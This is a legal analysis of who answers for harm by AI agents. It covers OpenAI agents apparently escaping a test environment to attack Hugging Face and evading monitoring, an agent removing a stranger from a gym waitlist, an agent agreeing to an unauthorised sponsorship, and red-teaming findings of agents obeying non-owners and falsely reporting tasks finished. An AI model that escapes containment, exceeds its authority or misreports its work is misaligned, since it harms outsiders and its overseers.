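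No court can convict an AI agent, so a prosecutor would have to prove that someone at OpenAI intended the break-in. The researchers apparently meant to keep the agents contained. Computer crime law mostly ignores carelessness, so running a dangerous test carelessly would probably not be enough for a conviction. The case would be stronger if an employee had watched the agents enter Hugging Face's systems and let them continue. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack, but even ignoring those signs would not prove that anyone meant the agents to attack Hugging Face.

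Better supervision might have prevented the attack. A 2013 EU directive allows courts to hold a company liable when poor supervision made a computer crime possible, but only if a person under the company's authority committed the crime. If a criminal had rented the same agents and used them to attack Hugging Face, that person would be an obvious defendant.

The American statute also lets victims sue for compensation if they lost at least $5,000. This doesn't help Hugging Face much, because it would have to prove the same intention. The statute expressly rules out such lawsuits over negligent software design.

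### When must a developer report an escape?

California has a law aimed specifically at companies that build the most capable models, the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It has been in force since January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

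| Kind of incident | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
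| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The definition of catastrophic risk comes close to covering what OpenAI's agents did. It includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or evading its developer's control. But these behaviours count only if they could contribute to harm on the scale in the table. An agent that escapes and wipes every computer in a town library would probably fall below that threshold.

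Arnold and Llerena divide the remaining part of the definition, deception, into three conditions and find each of them uncertain. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to finish the task without hiding anything. OpenAI had designed the test to provoke cyberattacks inside a closed environment, and probably not to provoke deception. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths. The agents' use of an unsanctioned message board, which became public later, might help to show that they escaped monitoring, but it does not show that they deceived anyone.

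A regulator could still reasonably see the escape as evidence of increased catastrophic risk. If agents can escape from a leading company's test environment and attack a stranger for two days before the company finds out, the next group might do something much worse. But the developer decides first whether to report, and it has an obvious interest in reading the law more narrowly. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the law requires a report only if a model deceived someone, but officials need the report to find out whether it did.

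Even a compulsory report would have given the state very little information. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the state must publish anonymised summaries every year from January 2027. The public learned far more than this from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures.

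SB 53 does more to prevent escapes than to get them reported. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that they get around oversight. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law's weakness is that each company writes its own framework, and a vague framework is easier to follow than a strict one.

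#### New York and Congress

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will take effect on 1 January 2027 and covers the same four kinds of incident. Illinois has adopted them too, according to Arnold and Llerena, so three states now share the same gap. New York shortens the deadline to 72 hours. That period starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by delaying a formal decision. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and victims cannot sue under the Act.

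An earlier version of the New York law had a wider list, which included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls and the unauthorised use of a model, according to National Law Review. A broken test environment sounds much like a failure of technical controls. New York dropped that wording when it aligned its law with California's.

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would be closer to the older list. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, lists four triggers for a report, three of which do not require any harm. Reports would be due within 72 hours. Like the other federal bills discussed, the bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

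### The EU's exemption for research

The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development that takes place before a model reaches the market, though companies that rely on this exemption must still obey other EU laws. The exemption does not cover testing in "real world conditions", which means trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory in order to collect data. Nobody intended OpenAI's agents to leave their test environment, so their escape onto the internet may not count as this kind of testing. The Act may therefore apply to a company that openly tries out an agent in a hospital, but not to one whose agent escapes into the hospital's network.

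The European Commission relies on separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including the risk of losing control. The Commission told Soares that these duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The Act's wording gives this view some support, because developers must deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its sale.

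Lawyers on the other side also have a good textual argument. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If an unreleased model is not legally a general-purpose model, the Act cannot attach duties to it at any stage. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around the moment when something goes on sale. Gori sees no agreement yet on what the AI Office may do about an unreleased model.

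Third, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model can count as being on the market, and so fall under the Act, even if the company never releases it. The Act's preamble makes an exception for a company's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes code for the company's commercial software might not qualify, but a model that only takes tests probably does, at least until it escapes. The exception matters in the Hugging Face case because, by OpenAI's account, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack.

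The exemption is much weaker for a model already on sale, because a company cannot claim that a test came before marketing if customers have been using the model for weeks. The Commission therefore has a better case with GPT-5.6 Sol than with OpenAI's unreleased model. OpenAI might reply that the tested version of Sol was a different, experimental product because it had no safety filters. That reply seems unattractive, since it would let a developer escape its duties by making a model more dangerous.

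#### Why the next escape might not be reportable

Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the words of the Act quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has made clear that a report does not amount to an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out the harms that make an incident serious:

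- death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This list has a lower threshold than California's because it has no minimum of 50 victims and includes harm to property. A voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed also covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, which signatories must report within five days.

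Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased model, and it did real damage to a company's systems. Another escape might involve only unreleased models or do no such damage. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack.

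Suppose that an agent running only on an unreleased model escapes, enters a small museum's computers and reads the catalogue without changing anything. The developer can argue that it had no duty to report the escape because the model was still in research. Even if the duty applied, the agent did not damage the museum's property. Whether the developer must report might then depend on whether the catalogue included donors' names and addresses, since reading those could breach data-protection rules. This is a strange criterion from the standpoint of safety, because the agent escaped in the same way whatever the museum kept in its files.

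Reporting rules can also miss harm that is spread across many small incidents. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises draft EU guidance for assuming that one agent causes one incident in a simple, traceable way. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. If each had entered a different museum's systems, a regulator might have received no reports, because each incident could have been too small to report.

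A company may also fail to file a report that the law requires. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software components. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident and that OpenAI did not. Press reports revealed the omission. OpenAI had faced no penalty by the time of her report in September. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, so OpenAI could object that a fine for failing to report in May would be retroactive.

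#### What the Commission has done so far

OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents about the summer's incidents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information to both companies and other leading developers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

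On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or January. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Stanciuc wrote on 6 December that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A case would probably also produce the first authoritative answer on whether the research exemption protects a test that goes wrong.

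The AI Office's other powers are less suited to this problem. It can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it cannot recall a model that has not been sold. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that developers can also say they have shut down the model and moved on to another. Pandit would prefer regulators to clarify what they can require in advance, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems.

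### A defence for products that never went on sale

None of these reporting laws compensates anyone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, may seem more promising for a private person whose data an escaped agent destroys. Suppose an agent wipes a server that holds a retired teacher's twenty years of birdsong recordings. The directive covers the loss of data not used for work, and the teacher would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

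But a manufacturer has a defence if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This defence, which makes sense for a carmaker whose prototype is stolen, would also protect a developer whose unreleased model escaped by itself. The directive's starting date creates a similar obstacle, because the new rules never apply to a model that never reaches the market or enters service. Product liability in the United States generally requires a commercial sale, so the teacher would do no better there.

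The teacher's lawyer could cite *Veedfald* (2001), a case from the EU's Court of Justice about a similar defence in the 1985 directive. A Danish hospital flushed a donated kidney with a fluid from another hospital's pharmacy, and the fluid ruined the kidney. The hospitals' owner argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation because it had made and used the fluid itself. The Court rejected the argument. It said that judges must interpret the defence strictly, and that the defence mainly covers products that someone other than the producer has taken out of the production process.

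OpenAI's agents escaped because the company's own security failed, not because someone stole them. But the Danish patient had come to the hospital for treatment with the fluid, while the teacher had no dealings with the developer. Gori asks whether it should be enough for a developer to say it did not want the escape, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent it. As the defence stands, a developer that took no precautions could rely on it as easily as a careful one. If the defence succeeded, the teacher would have to prove negligence under national law.

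Hugging Face could not use the directive in any case, because only individuals can claim.

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided most of these obstacles by using two older and broader laws. On 16 November 2026, he filed a lawsuit in San Francisco under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither law mentions AI, depends on whether a model was on sale, or requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to break into anything.

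**Public nuisance** is an activity that unreasonably interferes with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean air or a passable road. The state has to prove that the interference is substantial and affects a considerable number of people, and that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial cause of it. The state's theory is that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew or should have known was flawed, and that this testing threatens anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

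California courts have sometimes applied public nuisance law to modern industry. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous. But Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend public nuisance to the marketing of opioids, because it feared that the doctrine would have no limits. OpenAI can argue that the attack on Hugging Face was a wrong against one company, and that even 80 such incidents would be separate private disputes. The state's best answer is that nobody could have predicted which company the agents would attack, so everyone online shared the risk.

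**The Unfair Competition Law** prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant supervision, while breaking its own internal policies. To prove deception, the state must show that such statements were likely to mislead people, but not that OpenAI meant to mislead them or that any customer lost money as a result.

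The deception claim is the more conventional of the two, and probably the easier to win if OpenAI's statements were as clear as the state alleges. But it depends on what OpenAI promised. A company that had promised nothing about its testing would be harder to sue for deception after an identical escape. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and prohibiting them from misleading people about whether they follow it.

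#### What the state wants

The state wants a court order to stop the practices, "abatement" of the nuisance, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties. The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint names two OpenAI entities, so if a court counted only the 80 losses of control, their combined maximum would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI.

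The sum could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted each of Johnson & Johnson's misleading communications and arrived at $302 million. Even so, an order setting out how OpenAI must contain and monitor its agents might matter more than the money, because it would create a specific duty to prevent another escape.

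The lawsuit also helps the state investigate OpenAI. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, as the office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state complains that it received mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Now that it has sued, it can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can settle disputes over what OpenAI must hand over.

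#### How OpenAI has replied

OpenAI replied in a statement to CNBC, which Smalley quotes, that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also objected that the lawsuit singles it out over "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab".

The first part of this reply may help OpenAI oppose a court order, since a judge will want to know whether the danger continues. The second part is weaker as a legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a classic American negligence case, tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have been warned about by radio. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Anthropic's and Google's disclosures might even help California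 show that the risk was foreseeable, although both companies made them after the July attack.

In early December, three weeks into the case, the court had not yet ruled. A public interest law nonprofit has filed a separate suit in a California court over the same attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they themselves have lost money or property.

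#### Would the victims be paid?

Suppose a small web-hosting company spent $40,000 checking and rebuilding its servers after escaped agents used them. Even if California won in court, the hosting company might get nothing. Civil penalties go to public funds. Abatement pays for removing a continuing danger, so in the lead paint case the money was for making homes safe, not for compensating children who were already ill. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can order the return of lost money, but generally only money or property that the defendant acquired. OpenAI never received the $40,000, which went to technicians. The hosting company might recover the value of the computing time the agents took, if a court accepted that as property.

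The company could bring its own claim for negligence. California's AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from arguing that its agents had acted autonomously, and the published reports would be useful evidence. The main difficulty would be the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, local businesses sued over the income they lost when thousands of residents moved away. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019 because the leak had not injured the businesses' owners or damaged their property. If the agents corrupted the hosting company's files, the company can argue that they damaged its property. If they only used its machines and left, OpenAI will argue that the cost of checking the machines is purely financial.

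Hugging Face is large enough to fight that argument in court or negotiate a private settlement. A lawyer would probably tell the hosting company that a lawsuit would cost more than $40,000.

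## Can contracts and agency law make someone answer for an AI agent?

The web-hosting company whose servers the escaped agents used had no contract with OpenAI, so it had to rely on tort law. But many people who lose money because of an AI agent have a contract with somebody, such as the firm that rented them the agent. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that contract "will generally be the primary basis" for dividing liability among the companies in an AI supply chain.

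### How a contract moves a loss

Suppose a letting agency pays $400 a month for an AI agent that handles its tenants' rent. The agent misreads a spreadsheet and refunds a month's rent to sixty tenants, and the letting agency never recovers $90,000 of it. How much the provider owes depends mostly on a few standard contract clauses.

The provider may have given a warranty, a promise that the agent will do certain things properly. It is more likely to have disclaimed warranties, including some that the law would otherwise read into the contract. It has probably also capped its liability. If the cap is twelve months' fees, the letting agency recovers at most $4,800, even if it proves that the provider was careless. Other terms may make the letting agency responsible for everything that happens through its account, so that the refunds count as its own. The letting agency may also have given an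 indemnity, a promise to cover the provider's losses if somebody else sues.

The big AI developers have used most of these clauses. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 offered the service "as is" and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the previous twelve months' fees. Businesses using the service under those terms had to indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims arising from their use. Anthropic's consumer terms of 2025 had a similar cap, based on six months' fees. Both companies indemnified commercial customers in return, but mainly against claims over copyright and other intellectual property, so that indemnity would not help with the refunds.

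A company in the middle of the chain can bear most of the loss. Suppose the letting agency's provider agreed to a higher liability cap of $100,000 to win the contract, but built its agent on a model whose developer caps its liability at $5,000. If the model caused the mistake, the provider pays the letting agency $90,000 and recovers only $5,000 from the developer. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls such companies the "squeezed middle".

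The law limits some of these clauses. In England, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions in standard terms must be reasonable.

Contracts can also create a duty to investigate where no regulator imposes one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) advises companies to include terms on record-keeping and on notifying customers of incidents in their contracts with suppliers of AI agents. With such terms, the letting agency could find out why the agent made the refunds. But only the parties to the contract can enforce them, and they can agree to keep the findings secret from other customers who use the same agent.

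### People who never signed

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, a principle lawyers call privity. Suppose the same agent sends a locksmith to the wrong flat, and a man who rents from a different landlord is locked out and breaks an ankle climbing through a window. He never accepted the $4,800 cap, so it does not limit his claim against the provider. He can't enforce the provider's promises either, because the provider made them to someone else. Instead, he has to show that somebody is liable in tort.

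The indemnity matters only after that. If a court orders the provider to pay him $50,000, the provider can demand the money from the letting agency. If the letting agency is bankrupt, the provider still owes him the full amount. If nobody was careless and no strict liability applies, then, in the Taskforce's words, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", and he bears the loss himself.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

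Agency law governs people who act for others, including their dealings with third parties. Suppose a restaurant owner (the principal) sends a manager (the agent) to buy a used oven for up to $3,000. If the manager agrees to $2,800, the owner has to pay because the manager had actual authority. If the manager agrees to $5,000, the owner may still have to pay under the doctrine of apparent authority, which applies if the owner gave the seller good reason to believe the manager could agree to that price. The owner can also become bound by approving the deal afterwards. If none of these applies, the seller can usually sue the manager for claiming authority the manager did not have.

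An employer is vicariously liable only for accidents that employees cause within the scope of their employment. That scope includes a delivery driver's short detour for coffee but not a "frolic", such as a private weekend trip in the van. If the driver causes an accident on a frolic, the victim can still sue the driver.

In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Adrian McCullagh argues that "AI agent" is a technological label and not an accurate legal one. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot agree to act for anyone or hold property. The oven seller could sue an unauthorised manager, and the crash victim could sue a driver on a frolic, but if a program had taken the place of either, there would be no one left to sue.

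The tests also fit AI agents badly. A frolic is easiest to recognise when employees pursue their own purposes, but an AI agent that does something outrageous may be pursuing the goal its user set. People also often give an agent far more access than the task needs. A restaurant owner who gives the manager the company credit card has not authorised the manager to buy a yacht, and the manager knows this. An AI agent with the same card number may have only a vague sentence from which to work out what it may buy.

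A case from early 2026, reported by the New York Times and recounted in *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026), shows the difficulty. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay a Swiss businessman 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

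Heyneman had not authorised the sponsorship, so the businessman would have had to argue that Heyneman had made the agent look authorised, perhaps by letting it negotiate in his name. American contract law offers a simpler route, because nearly every state has a statute under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. These statutes treat the program as its user's tool, but they date from around 2000, when electronic agents typically placed routine orders and did not negotiate with strangers.

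### Moffatt and Mobley

Courts have sometimes held companies responsible for what their software does without deciding whether it is an agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for travel after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this argument remarkable and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a page or from a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had been negligent. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not give the tribunal the relevant part.

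Moffatt received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind courts, but according to Slaughter and May, the Taskforce expects a similar result in England. It thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot on a business's website as speaking for the business. Someone who only passes on text that they label as AI-generated is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

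*Mobley v. Workday* does use agency law, but the alleged agent is a company. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected each time. He sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

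This reasoning helps only in some cases. The discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, so Mobley could sue Workday directly once he had plausibly alleged that it was an agent. The man with the broken ankle has no such statute to rely on, so he would still have to prove that the provider was careless.

### The gym waiting list

The Australian fitness-class case is a better test, because the person who lost out had no contract with the user or with the companies behind the agent. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* is the fullest account in English apart from the original ABC report. A man called Andrew asked OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model (here, Anthropic's Claude) into an agent, to book gym classes. The agent found it could book months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the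 waiting list for one class and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top.

The agent reported that it had tested a flaw in the booking system by removing the person who was first on the waiting list. Andrew told it to undo this, but the system let members remove each other from the list without letting them add each other. The person therefore lost first place on the waiting list, not a place in the class as some reports said, and apparently nobody told them.

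Accounts differ on whether the agent removed the stranger before or after Andrew asked to move up. Information Age reported that many readers also doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products.

#### Whom could the stranger sue?

Andrew is the obvious defendant. If he asked to jump the queue before the agent removed the stranger, he requested something no ordinary member could do, and a court might think he should have expected trouble. If the agent had already removed the stranger, he had asked only for bookings. Either way, the stranger lost only a chance of getting into a class. Australian courts allow negligence claims for purely financial loss only in limited circumstances, and first place in a queue is hard to value in money.

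**The makers of OpenClaw** give their program away. Australian consumer law counts software as goods, but its strict liability for unsafe goods covers injury and property damage, not lost places. The stranger would instead have to show that the makers owed a duty of care to members of a gym they had never heard of.

**Anthropic** is even further removed, since OpenClaw is not its product. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies usually refuse to behave like this. The stranger could cite that remark to argue that a careful developer could have prevented the harm. But Steinberger also pointed out that the reports did not name the exact model.

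**The gym** is the only one of the four that had a contract with the stranger. Australian law requires a business to provide services to consumers with due care, and a booking system that lets any member cancel another's place arguably breaches that duty. The stranger's best claim is therefore against the gym, even though the gym may never have used AI. The gym could then claim against its software supplier, subject to any liability cap they had agreed.

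The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, responded the day after the ABC's report. It advised people to approve their agents' actions, especially when other users might be affected, and advised online services to check who is making a request. This was only advice and did not deal with liability.

#### If it had been a clinic

Suppose the agent had done the same thing to a skin clinic's waiting list, and the patient it removed had a melanoma that doctors found four months late. That patient would have suffered a physical injury, so it would be much easier to argue that others owed them a duty of care. The main question would then be whether anyone should have foreseen the injury.

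According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". (The statement covers only England and Wales, so we move the clinic there.)

As in Herbosch's account of American negligence law, a lot depends on how broadly a court describes what had to be foreseeable. The Australian Signals Directorate had already warned that agents may exploit loopholes to reach a goal in ways their users do not want. If the court describes the act that broadly, a developer can hardly call it unforeseeable, and each widely reported incident weakens that defence.

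The patient would also have to prove what caused the harm. The Taskforce warned of possible "liability gaps" here, according to Law Gazette. A&O Shearman describes some ways around the problem. If a defendant failed to keep records, a court can draw inferences in the patient's favour. In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002), an asbestos case, no one could show scientifically which employer's carelessness had caused a disease, and the court accepted proof that each had materially increased the risk.

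#### The Taskforce's unanswered question

The Taskforce thinks greater autonomy makes a developer's liability more likely, but it acknowledges that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for more autonomous agents, or for groups of agents, without developing tort law further. Both can be true. When a user gives an agent only a goal, the outcome depends more on how the developer built the system, which is a reason to hold the developer responsible. But the developer is also less able to predict any particular act. The statement does not settle which of these should count for more.

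It also leaves out how AI systems form contracts, as Whittaker notes, so it would not settle whether Heyneman owed the Swiss businessman the sponsorship.

### Dividing liability by reading the log

In June 2026, Yao proposed a framework that would base responsibility on how a person and an agent were working together when the harm occurred. A court would use the agent's log to answer four questions about the harmful step. Did a human set an overall goal? Does a chain of smaller goals and actions connect that goal to the step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or affected outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

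If the step was a means to the user's goal, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. A homeowner who hires a builder to replace a roof and leaves the methods to the builder is generally not liable if the builder drops a tile on a passer-by. Likewise, the user would not ordinarily be liable for means they neither controlled nor knowingly approved. The developer or deployer might be liable for letting the agent take such a step without confirmation. If the agent replaced the user's goal with another, Yao treats this as a frolic. The user would not be liable, and the developer would face strict product liability.

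In the gym case, the answer could depend on the disputed order of events. If Andrew had already asked to move up, removing the person at the front was a means to his goal, though a bad one. If he had asked only for bookings and the agent was testing what it could do, the removal is much less connected to his request and looks more like a frolic.

The framework has the advantage of using evidence that courts can read, since nobody has to work out what the model "intended". But the analogies only partly support it. When a homeowner or an employer escapes liability, the victim can still sue the builder or the driver, and software has no such defendant. Yao puts the developer in that role, which may be good policy but does not follow from the old rules. American product liability is also too narrow for Yao's solution, and would not cover a lost place in a queue or an unwanted sponsorship.

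Missing logs are a practical problem too. Yao would let courts infer that the missing records would have hurt the case of whoever controlled them. That may be the user if the program runs on the user's own computer.

### When several agents are involved

Suppose the clinic has an AI receptionist from another company. The user's agent falsely reports to the receptionist that the first patient has withdrawn, and the receptionist deletes the booking. The patient's own agent receives the cancellation notice and files it as junk mail. The three agents have three different owners and probably several developers. If all the owners and developers were careless, the patient has many defendants, and the English principle of material contribution may help to prove causation. But the patient may have no one to hold liable if each of them took reasonable care with its own agent.

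Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents of Chaos* that agents make mistakes like these. They set up six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, long-term memory and the ability to run commands, and could talk to people and sometimes to other agents on the chat service Discord. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

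They recorded eleven cases of failure. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed private information, or believed someone who impersonated the owner. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. One agent that was supposed to keep a secret had no way to delete an email, so it disabled its whole email program. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. The agents also resisted some attacks, and one refused to help send emails under a false identity.

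The study shows that these failures are possible but does not measure how often they happen, since the researchers were trying to cause them. Most actions also started with a human instruction, and newer models may do better.

Shapira and colleagues don't settle who is legally responsible, but their terms help clarify the question. They distinguish the agent's owner, who sets it up and controls its permissions, from the provider of its model and from "non-owners", who can talk to the agent but have no authority over it. Non-owners have no clear place in the usual chain of developer, deployer and user. If a stranger persuades a firm's agent to delete the firm's files, the stranger gave the instruction, the owner gave the agent the power to carry it out, and the provider trained the model that followed the instruction. If the deletion also harms someone outside the firm, that person may see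 only the agent.

### Finding the owner

The victim may not know whose agent caused the harm. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain that the evidence is split between the victim and the company that hosts the model. The victim sees what the agent did but not which account paid for its model. The hosting company logs every call and the account behind it, but cannot easily tell which customer's session caused the harm. After Hugging Face was attacked, it had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic itself and ask it to intervene.

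They propose a method like putting dye in a river to find out where it flows:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body puts a distinctive text where the agent will read it, for example an unusual reference number in a reply to its email.
3. It asks the companies that host models to search their logs for the text within a short period.
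4. The company that finds it can identify the account, warn or suspend the customer, and give the police the customer's details if the law requires it.

A dishonest owner might rewrite incoming messages to remove the reference number. To counter this, the researchers hide the signal in information the agent needs, such as the subject and tone of a phone call, so that removing it makes the agent worse at its task. In their tests on real agents, simple text markers identified the session almost perfectly when owners did not try to evade them, and the subtler signals survived attempts to disguise them.

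The method does not work for agents whose owners run the model on their own computers. It also requires the agent to keep reading, so it is more useful against a persistent scam than against an agent that deletes one booking and stops. In the gym case, the agent was presumably logged in as Andrew, so the booking company could have looked him up without this method. The difficulty was probably that the stranger needed someone to tell them there was anything to look for.

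### The AI AGENT Act

A US Senate bill would make some agents easier to identify. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill is mainly about competition and would require large online platforms to let customers use outside agents for tasks like shopping, on the same terms as customers acting for themselves. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the agents would enter through a separate interface, so a platform could check them and block dangerous ones.

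Companies that provide AI agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, and keep records of what the agents do. They would also owe their users duties that no contract could waive, such as following instructions, protecting data and avoiding foreseeable harm. The FTC could seek penalties for violations. California's AB 316 already stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but it does not create duties like these.

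The bill in Congress would not settle when an agent can bind its user to a contract, or who bears the loss when the agent acts without authority. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The user, the hotel, the booking platform or the agent's provider could have to pay the difference. The bill was still before the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote, and it faces the same January 2027 deadline as the other federal bills.

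## Does naming one answerable party in advance work?

The AI AGENT Act would make an agent's provider easier to find, but a court would still have to decide after the harm whether the provider, the user or someone else should pay. Some laws decide this beforehand. Britain has written one for self-driving vehicles, and nuclear law has done so for more than sixty years.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

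Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle must first be able to drive itself safely and legally without a person watching the road in case they need to intervene. The government can then authorise it for particular places and conditions, such as motorways in daylight. A car with Tesla's Autopilot would fail this test because its driver has to keep watching the road, and that driver would remain responsible for how the car drives.

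Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which will probably be the manufacturer or the company that wrote the driving software. The entity must have a good reputation and sound finances, and be able to keep the vehicle up to the test's standard. It is named in a public register, so nobody has to trace a supply chain to find it after a crash.

According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the authorised entity is responsible for the way the vehicle drives. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence for a human driver, even a single illegal U-turn, the government can penalise the entity or suspend the authorisation. The government can also order compensation if the entity breaks a regulatory requirement and road users suffer as a result. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the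 law firm CMS, even "inconvenience" or "annoyance" can qualify.

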